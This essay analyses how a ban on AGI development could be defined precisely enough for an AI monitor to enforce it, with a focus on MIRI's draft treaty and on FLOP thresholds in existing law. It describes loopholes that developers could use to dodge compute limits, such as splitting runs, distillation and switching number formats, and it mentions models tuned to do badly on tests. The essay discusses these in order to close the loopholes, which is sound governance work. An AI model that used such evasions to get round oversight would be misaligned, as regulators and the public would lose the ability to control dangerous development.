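# Defining prohibited AGI development precisely enough for automated enforcement

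## What the definition has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though the threshold varies by author. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI far better than humans at all of them. Some people who expect building either one to cause a catastrophe want an AI system to enforce a ban. This system, the monitor, would watch computing worldwide, detect forbidden development, and either stop it or order someone to stop it. The monitor needs a definition of forbidden development based on things it can observe. The best-known proposals for an AI enforcer don't include one, and people who have drafted detailed definitions wrote them for human inspectors.

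### From the AI Nanny to a treaty

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an early and very ambitious version of the idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He described a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would delay the Singularity (runaway technological change driven by superhuman AI) until humanity knew how to make it go well, and would hand over power within 200 years. He developed the proposal further in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012).

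The prohibition is one line in the Nanny's list of goals, requiring it to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out the others. Goertzel listed no such technologies because he expected the Nanny to recognise them unaided. When critics asked how it would spot a new technology smarter than itself, he told them to imagine an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. Others objected that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals precisely, and he granted that this was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". As a partial remedy, he added the goal of staying open-minded about whether it had misinterpreted the other goals, but he conceded that the Nanny could misinterpret that one too.

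Goertzel's version relies on the enforcer's intelligence, instead of a definition, to identify prohibited development. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a "Friendly" superintelligence, the same problems the Nanny was supposed to give people more time to solve. A good written definition is attractive partly because a much simpler machine might be able to apply it.

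In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation unless states acquire extraordinary powers of policing and global governance. He left open whether the hypothesis is true. To show what intensive policing could look like, he sketched a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When the algorithms flag something suspicious, a human officer looks at the feed and decides what to do.

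Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that whoever first has a controllable AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", one large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train most AI. He does not advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, and he concludes that no system weak enough to be safe could perform one. "Every GPU" is an easy definition to apply, but enforcing it would also remove the chips from gaming computers and university laboratories.

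The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 give the use of force back to governments. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories came from both the political left and right, and included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (Miotti, 2026). In Britain, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026) urged the government to lead an international pause. By September 2026, Alex Sobel had introduced a bill in the UK Parliament, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced legislation in the United States, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers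 asked the government to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion that governments could enforce a ban on AGI development because advanced AI needs a large industrial process. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and the data centres that hold the chips draw as much power as small cities. This is a decent argument about where a monitor should look, but it doesn't specify which activities the monitor should flag.

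A sceptical reply in Persuasion argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like "beauty" or "virtue" than a measurable attribute, and that test scores are a poor guide to competence, since a machine that passes the bar exam may still be unfit to practise law. It favours government standards and testing over a ban. The objection is strong against a law that prohibits superintelligence without defining it further. It is weaker against a limit on something countable, because inspectors can count chips or arithmetic operations without agreeing on what intelligence is. But whoever sets the limit still needs some view of which systems are dangerous.

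### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text to come out of this movement is an example treaty by four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone ASI, possibly for decades, until someone can develop it safely. Members would limit the scale of AI training, keep track of AI chips and restrict some research. The draft has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses, and most of the definitions are in Article II. No government has adopted it. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses. The draft also relies on people, not an AI, for enforcement. American and Chinese inspectors on site would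 have to approve each of the larger permitted training runs in writing. Still, because the draft has specific wording, it is the best available material for asking what a machine could do with such wording.

### How developers make a model

Most of that wording concerns training. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets these parameters, and a single instance of it is called a training run. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

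Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text or other data. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that solve a set problem. Inference is the ordinary use of the finished model, in which somebody types a question and the computer calculates an answer without changing the parameters.

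AI computation is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. One NVIDIA H100, a chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Even at that speed, it would need nearly 130 years to do the training, while several thousand H100s together would need weeks. Large training runs therefore take place in data centres, where an inspector or a monitor can take measurements.

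### The target and the proxy

Suppose that five thousand chips in one of those data centres have been working on a single job for three weeks. A monitor can meter the electricity, count the chips and time the traffic between them. If the operator gives it access, it can also read the training code and data. But it cannot determine from any of this whether the finished model will be a superintelligence (ASI), which Scher and colleagues define as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Tests might settle the question once the model is trained, but if it is a superintelligence, the ban will already have failed to prevent its creation.

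A ban's target is the outcome it is meant to prevent. The monitor cannot observe the target in time, so the text has to name a proxy, an observable quantity or feature that stands in for it. The trigger is the condition on that proxy that makes the monitor act. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computing resources, which they call "an available proxy".

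There are four main kinds of trigger, and a draft can combine them:

- A compute trigger counts computation and catches whatever exceeds a set amount, as the MIRI draft does with its limits in FLOP.
- A capability trigger depends on what a trained system manages to do in tests.
- A method trigger names ways of building AI, either the forbidden ones or, in the case of a whitelist, the only permitted ones.
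- A purpose trigger depends on what the developer is trying to create, which the MIRI drafters simply presume in some circumstances.

### Four tests for a trigger

Bostrom asks three things about any activity that a surveillance system is meant to intercept: how long it takes, how observable it is, and whether one can distinguish it from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. When a machine polices AI development, it helps to expand these questions into four tests.

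A trigger must be observable before the harm, so how early it must come depends on when one thinks the harm begins. Scher and colleagues want to stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes training it, because afterwards governments would also have to control every use of it. On their view, a trigger based on a product launch is useless. Someone who thinks a dangerous model does no damage until people run it at scale could accept a later trigger.

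A machine must also be able to apply the definition. The monitor should reach a yes or a no from the inputs it has, and two copies with the same inputs should reach the same answer. "More than five thousand chips" meets this requirement if there is a rule for counting chips, but "could destroy humanity" and "unreasonably dangerous" do not until someone supplies a procedure for determining whether they apply.

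Those two tests are easy to pass if nothing else matters. For example, a meter is enough to enforce a ban on any building that draws more than 100 megawatts, promptly and without argument. But a developer could stay under the limit by spreading the work over several buildings, so the ban does badly on the next requirement, which is that the trigger track the danger. The rule should catch all dangerous development and nothing else, even after developers have read it and adapted.

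A trigger has to leave legitimate work alone, and the megawatt rule would close aluminium smelters too. In an extreme illustration of this problem, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. The authorities cannot observe who intends to make one, so they ban glass and confiscate window panes. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine hostile to the measure, makes the same complaint about the Sanders bill. It argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, and that the sponsors' own account shows this. If that is right, the definition would cover products that people rely on now, whatever the sponsors intended.

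It is hard to satisfy all four requirements at once. A ban on "superintelligence" covers exactly the dangerous development, but a monitor cannot apply it. Wording that a monitor can apply will miss some dangerous work or prohibit some harmless work.

### What changes when a machine applies the text

Vague laws work tolerably well because people decide how to apply them. A police officer overlooks a trivial breach, a prosecutor drops a silly case, and a court reads a clumsy clause in light of its purpose. Bostrom's Panopticon keeps people in this role, since an officer can ask the wearer for an explanation before sending anyone. The MIRI draft does too, with inspectors and a dispute procedure that gives a state five days to answer an inquiry. If a monitor halts computations itself, without a person reviewing the decision first, the wording alone has to determine which ones are stopped.

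The draft's definition of AI shows how much definitions normally rely on human judgment. It covers any computer system whose tasks call for thinking, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical world, in social life or on networks. Scher and colleagues admit that this is possibly too broad, and that it should not apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheck. A human inspector would know to exempt spellcheck without being told. An automated monitor that took the definition literally would count it as AI and subject it to every rule for AI systems, unless the exception were written down.

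Scale makes such a mistake worse. An inspector who misreads a clause gets one facility wrong, but copies of the same monitor make the same mistake at every similar facility on the same day. Speed leaves no time to object, because the order to stop takes effect in seconds and an appeal takes weeks. Public agencies that automated benefit and debt decisions have had the same problem. But speed is also much of the reason for wanting a monitor. Goertzel thought regulators were too slow and too unsophisticated to keep up with the technology, and if an enforcer had to wait for a court, the training run might finish first.

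Human discretion also guards against people who obey the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. A developer might halt training just below the limit, rename the half-finished model and resume training from the same parameters. A judge would call that one training run, but a monitor applying a literal definition with no clause on continuation would record two lawful ones. A monitor built on a language model might detect the evasion, because such models can interpret loosely worded instructions. But the definition in force would then be the model's interpretation of the text, which the drafters could probe with test cases but could not read in the text itself.

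## Choosing which computing quantity to measure

A drafter who wants a compute trigger must choose which quantity to monitor. Seven appear in laws and proposals. Some measure a particular job, such as the number of operations used to train one model. Others measure equipment, such as the speed of a cluster, a set of chips connected to work together.

| Quantity | What the monitor counts | When the figure is available | Who can check it | What it misses |
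|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | Operations that go into training a model | As an estimate before the run, exactly afterwards | Data-centre operators, inspectors | Better algorithms and data, and gains made after training |
| Post-training FLOP | Operations that refine an existing model | As an estimate before each run | The same people, if they know which model the run started from | Small runs that add a lot of skill |
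| Inference compute | Operations that produce answers | Only while people use the model | Whoever hosts the model | Dangerous models that are cheap to run |
| Cluster speed | Peak FLOP per second of connected chips | On installation | Inspectors, chip sellers | What the chips are doing, and for how long |
| Accelerator memory | Gigabytes attached to the AI chips | On installation | Inspectors, chip sellers | The same |
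| Network bandwidth | Gigabits per second between machines | On installation | Inspectors, network operators | Training methods that need little communication |
| Money spent | Chip rental, data and other purchases | As a budget before, as accounts afterwards | Auditors | Falling prices, and hardware the developer already owns |

Total training FLOP is the strongest candidate for the main trigger. Developers can estimate it before training begins, because large runs are expensive and companies plan them carefully (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), cloud companies can also check a customer's total without looking at the customer's data, because they charge for chips by the hour.

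The equipment measures are available even earlier, but they only show what somebody could do with the equipment. Ten thousand fast chips might be used to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), another proposal for a pause, uses FLOP as the main trigger and the bandwidth between chips as a supplementary sign of training capacity.

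Money is mostly useful as a cross-check. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, observe that cost and computation can diverge, because data written by people is expensive and takes no computation, while machine-generated data is the reverse. They recommend a separate limit on each, with the rules applying to anyone who exceeds either one. A developer who buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computation produced them, but will have an invoice showing the price. A fixed dollar limit allows more computation as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years.

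### The MIRI limits

The MIRI draft limits both training runs and hardware. It bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and any post-training run above 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers must report runs above 10<sup>22</sup> in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and wait for approval. They can do smaller runs without reporting them.

Post-training has a tighter cap because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop large modifications to them. Their text therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

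The limit on equipment makes secret training harder. Owners would have to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster is covered if its speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together on a job.

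A cap on cluster size also limits how quickly a cluster can reach a cap on total operations. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform 16 × 989 trillion operations a second, or about 1.58×10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate, they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 731 days. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent use, the same cluster would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban threshold.

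Scher and colleagues also give 7.3 days to reach the reporting line and two years to reach the ban threshold, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent use. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so this is the same speed as 16-bit arithmetic at full use. Full use in 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in one year, which is the worst case for the monitor and probably unrealistic. A small hidden cluster could therefore cross the reporting line within days or weeks, but it would have to stay hidden for a year or more to reach the ban threshold. A two-year run would be unprecedented and might be detected, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

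The memory limit is meant to prevent illicit distributed training, in which somebody splits a run among many small clusters. In the simplest version, each cluster has to hold a working copy of the model, so its memory limits the model's size. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A common training recipe needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so that is enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters. The limit would also cover ten chips that are as fast as an H100 but have 140 gigabytes each, even though their combined speed is well below the speed threshold.

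A monitor could easily apply the numbers in this definition, but some of the wording would be harder to apply. The definition doesn't say how close chips must be to count as "physically co-located". If two unrelated firms on different floors of an office block each own ten H100s, a literal reading would count them as one cluster of 20. Scher and colleagues chose the 25-gigabit figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, but some distributed methods exchange updates only occasionally and could use slower links. The phrase "networked to perform workloads together" would cover those methods, but the monitor would have to know what the chips were computing, which it cannot learn from a cable's capacity.

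### Counting the operations in a run

There are two ways to calculate a run's total FLOP. The parameter-based method uses the approximation

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a fragment of text, usually a word or part of one. To process a token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the total is six. The formula ignores some smaller costs, notably extra work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once.

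For example, DeepSeek, which also developed R1, reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use for each token. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This agrees with the 3×10<sup>24</sup> that Scher and colleagues give and is more than three times their limit.

The hardware-based method, described in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), multiplies each chip's peak speed by the time it ran and the share of its capacity in use. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, which have the H100's peak speed. At full use, the chips would have performed 9.5×10<sup>24</sup> operations in 16-bit arithmetic, but they achieved about 35 per cent of that. A monitor that knew only the chip-hours and assumed full use would therefore overstate the run's computation almost threefold. A monitor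 that can use both methods can check one against the other. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposes using that comparison to verify what developers declare.

The same model shows why the text has to specify which parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of them to process each token. Hooker (2024) complains in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that existing rules don't clearly specify how to treat these designs. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6×10<sup>25</sup> operations, eighteen times too many, because it would include multiplications that no chip performed. If several experts are trained separately and joined later, though, the count should include each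 expert's training.

To save memory, developers also often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If they redo the whole first pass, each parameter requires eight operations per token instead of six, and a run like DeepSeek-V3's would total 4.4×10<sup>24</sup> operations. Some earlier guidance leaves out this repeated work. Casper and colleagues would count every operation the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero, to leave less room for manipulating the total.

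Heim and Koessler think these details are not critical, because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year and a modest error makes little difference. That is reasonable for sorting models into large and small, but less so if a machine stops the run at a fixed number. With a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a run planned at 9×10<sup>23</sup> under one convention could be well over the limit under another, and the monitor would stop it before anyone had decided which convention was correct.

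### Number formats

Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and developers have learned to train well with them. If a rule converted all operations to 16-bit equivalents in proportion to length, an 8-bit operation would count as half, and a developer could perform 2×10<sup>24</sup> of them under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. The MIRI draft prevents this by using the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the number of operations performed, so an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two.

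This is a sensible rule for a monitor, but the draft gives a conversion formula only for chip speed, so readers must infer the one for total operations. The draft also refers to "floating-point" operations, so a developer who trained with integers might claim to have performed none. The American laws avoid that argument by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

### What belongs in the total

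Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known statistical relationship between compute and performance describes pre-training, and that fine-tuning (a common form of post-training) typically uses about 1 per cent as much compute. Measuring again each time somebody adjusts a model would also be a heavy burden, especially for small firms that adapt other people's models. But they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their 1 per cent figure also predates most reasoning models, which get much of their ability from post-training. Erben and colleagues report that, of the companies making such models, only DeepSeek has shared details of how it divides its compute.

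Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts the computation used in activities intended to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, meaning training data that another model produces. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies.

The MIRI text defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, and its examples include "iterative self-play", in which a model learns from games or problems it sets itself. Generating a synthetic dataset before training is ordinary inference, so on a literal reading it adds nothing to the training total, even though the computation could be nearly the same as in self-play. To close this gap, a monitor would need a clause that counts data generation wherever and whenever it takes place.

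Distillation is a harder case. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation. Casper and colleagues note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek distilled to help make V3. If a student's compute count excludes the teacher's training, developers can move dangerous abilities into models with low counts. But counting all of the teacher's training would put every student of a model above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over the MIRI limit, even a tiny translation program for a phone.

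*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests a compromise: assume that reusing a model reduces the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A student model trained with 2×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could then count as 2×10<sup>24</sup>. This is crude, but software can apply it if the source of the training data is recorded. Casper and colleagues would exempt reuse of models that anyone can download free, since everybody already has their abilities, unless the developer itself released them recently, for instance within the previous six months. That exemption makes sense for a reporting law, but in a ban it would leave open the cheapest way around the limit, which is to reuse a free model.

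Casper and colleagues also want to count computing used on discarded branches, the parts of a project that developers abandon on the way to the final model. Otherwise a company could avoid counting much of its work by describing it as discarded. The MIRI definition covers one such case, large searches in which a developer trains a model under many settings to find the best. A broader rule would have to exclude some work, because the total for all student experiments at a university might exceed the limit even if none of them trained a large model.

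How to count related runs is the most urgent problem, since splitting a run takes no technical skill. The MIRI limits apply to each run, and the text does not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. A developer could give an old model eleven rounds of post-training at 9×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each. Every round would be legal, but the total would be nearly ten times the cap. Inspectors would presumably notice, since they would have to approve each round.

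The simplest safeguard for an automated monitor is a running total of training compute attached to each saved copy of a model. Any new run would start from the total of the copy it modifies, and a model merged from several others would start from their sum. Models older than the agreement would start at zero on the day it took effect, since many would otherwise already be over the limit. The total would also cover "model expansion", in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of training compute.

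*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a rival proposal for stopping AGI, uses a much broader measure. For any model output, it counts every digital computation that could have changed that output. The count goes back through the training, the data and any other models that helped produce the data, and ends only where a person has made "a significant change to the input". Developers could not escape this definition through distillation or relabelling. But it requires a reliable history of every dataset, and a monitor would need further instructions to decide which changes are "significant".

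### Inference compute

Measuring training compute, however accurately, doesn't capture the compute used to improve a model's answers after training. A developer can let a model reason at length before answering, or have it produce a thousand answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained at the MIRI limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, but it would need much more compute per answer. For mathematics and programming, they think 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

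Extra inference can substitute for training only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that each way of using extra inference tends to reach a plateau, and that getting past one takes substantial research. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the computation might be unable to use most of it. The paper nonetheless regards the substitution as a threat to the whole approach of training thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still lists inference among the things that current thresholds do not capture.

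Adding inference to the trigger is difficult because the total then depends on how people use a model as well as how developers made it. A host can easily meter all the inference in a data centre, but a million people asking for recipes could use as much computation as one system working for a week on a weapon design. A useful limit would have to apply to a single task, and someone would have to define where a task begins and ends. *Keep the Future Human* instead defines a rate, which is the computation behind each new output divided by the time since the last one. This would at least distinguish a system that computes intensively for one series of outputs from one that has many users, provided the monitor can tell which outputs belong to the same series.

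The MIRI draft has no FLOP cap on inference and lets people keep using existing models. Its monitoring would first determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. This is enough if the only danger is a more capable set of parameters, but it does not address an existing model that becomes dangerous when someone gives it a thousand times more computation.

### The lines in existing law

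Several governments already use compute thresholds. The main ones as of late 2026 are below, along with one from an American order that is no longer in force.

| Text | Line | What follows from crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, cumulative | Notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity | In force |
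| European Commission guidelines | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Classification as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright | Non-binding |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later modifications | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from the largest developers | In force |
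| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |

A company that crosses one of these thresholds may continue training, but has to notify, test or publish. Under the AI Act, crossing the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which the company can try to rebut. The 10<sup>23</sup> threshold has even less legal force because it comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines (summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025), which the law firm Paul, Weiss describes as non-binding in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines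 on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

Those guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the American order to start counting fine-tuning at 15 per cent, because they had found a small but measurable improvement in performance at about that level. Both thresholds are proportions, so the more computation the original used, the more a modification can use. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, ten times the MIRI cap on post-training. A fixed cap is easier to apply, because the monitor doesn't need to know how much computation the original used, which developers often keep secret.

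Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that Executive Order 14110 also set a threshold for hardware. It covered clusters in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak speed of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. That speed is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, while the threshold in the MIRI draft is 16.

Because the existing thresholds trigger only duties, mistakes do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for registration because, at worst, some companies would do more paperwork than regulators intended. A mistake is much more serious when it halts a project. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. The MIRI draft does the opposite, attaching its strictest requirement, a ban, to a threshold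 one-tenth of the EU's and one-hundredth of California's.

### Whether computation tracks danger

Hooker argues that hard-coded thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models can beat much larger ones, as when Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods, which a FLOP count doesn't measure, account for much of the difference. Hooker adds that published scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model guesses the next piece of text, not the scale at which a dangerous skill will appear. No government has explained why it chose 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

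She also shows how developers could evade the thresholds. The American order set a lower limit for models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. She would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically each year, combined with an index of several risk measures.

Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's criticism. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy". Still, they think Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds, which is to identify models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits that purpose because regulators can measure it cheaply and early. A developer also can't reduce compute without changing its methods or making the model weaker, whereas it could tune a model to do badly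 on a particular test. Capability evaluations and some other measures track danger better, but they are harder to carry out and come later. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond.

Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, are more cautious a year later. They report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data, self-play and long reasoning. They still consider compute the best measure available before release, but recommend it for finding the ten to twenty most advanced models rather than for tracking a fixed level of capability.

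The standard defence of compute thresholds supports using them as a filter, but gives little support to a ban. Heim and Koessler think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) more directly opposes using compute to define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, which is how the MIRI draft uses it.

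The Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers partly by repeating that tests on a finished model come too late. It also expects FLOP to track capability better under the agreement than it does now, because the agreement would restrict research into better algorithms and, to some extent, improvements in data. This is a fair reply to Hooker, whose examples come from a period of unrestricted research. But it makes the FLOP limit depend on a research ban, and forbidden research can't be counted the way operations can.

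## Setting the limit and keeping it current

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train an AGI, so a drafter who limits training FLOP must choose the number largely by judgement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. It concedes that nobody knows how high a limit would be too high, and calls its own figures a gamble. In setting the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it assumes that this much computation can't produce a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. It sets the reporting threshold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, below which nobody has to ask permission, on the assumption that even a developer with illicitly improved methods couldn't produce a superintelligence with less.

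### Stopping short of the frontier

The limit is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The institute would ban new models of the same size as today's, even though it doesn't think today's models are dangerous in the relevant sense.

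The main reason to err on the low side is that a limit set too high does more damage than one set too low. A limit that is too low deprives people of some benefits until governments raise it, but one that is too high may let somebody train a model that nobody can control, and ordering its deletion may not help. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

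That comparison supports a low limit, but it would justify 10<sup>22</sup> just as well as 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues chose 10<sup>24</sup> based on experience with models near the state of the art in August 2025. They judged that training on a slightly smaller scale was safe with the algorithms of the time, and set the limit there. They note that arms treaties have also set limits below what states already had. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

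They also wanted a buffer because they imagine the agreement taking effect one to two years after they wrote it, when developers will get more capability from each FLOP. The best models may also already be close to dangerous abilities. By late 2025, AI companies were saying they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

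The right limit also depends on the ban's purpose. Someone worried about job losses might want a limit so low that nobody ever trains a model better than the existing ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute only wants to prevent superintelligence and similarly unacceptable systems. It hopes the dangerous level lies above today's frontier, but because it can't tell how far above, it proposes a limit below the frontier. A government that thought the danger was further off could accept the same reasoning and choose 10<sup>26</sup>.

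A low limit has two main drawbacks. First, although people could keep using existing models, in most fields nobody could train a better replacement. The institute accepts that too low a limit would sacrifice "a huge amount of value". Second, a low limit requires more surveillance, because smaller training runs are harder to notice. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10<sup>24</sup> on 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. To enforce a lower limit, governments would therefore have to search for and inspect many more chip owners, most of whom are not trying to build anything like an AGI. The institute recognises that this favours a higher limit, but says it gave the point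 little weight.

### Why scaling laws don't supply the number

AI companies use small experiments to predict how well a large model will do, which might seem to be what a drafter needs. The relationships they rely on are called scaling laws. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from a widely used one:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. As a developer increases N and D, the last two terms shrink and L approaches E, the error that no model can avoid. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a drafter could use the law to estimate the error of a model trained at any proposed limit.

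But Hooker's objection applies here, because a fall in error from, say, 1.9 to 1.8 doesn't show whether the model will be able to design a pathogen. A drafter would have to connect the error to test scores, and then the scores to what a model can do in the world, a step that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls notoriously difficult. It is even harder for an ability that no model has yet shown, because there are no past cases to fit a curve to.

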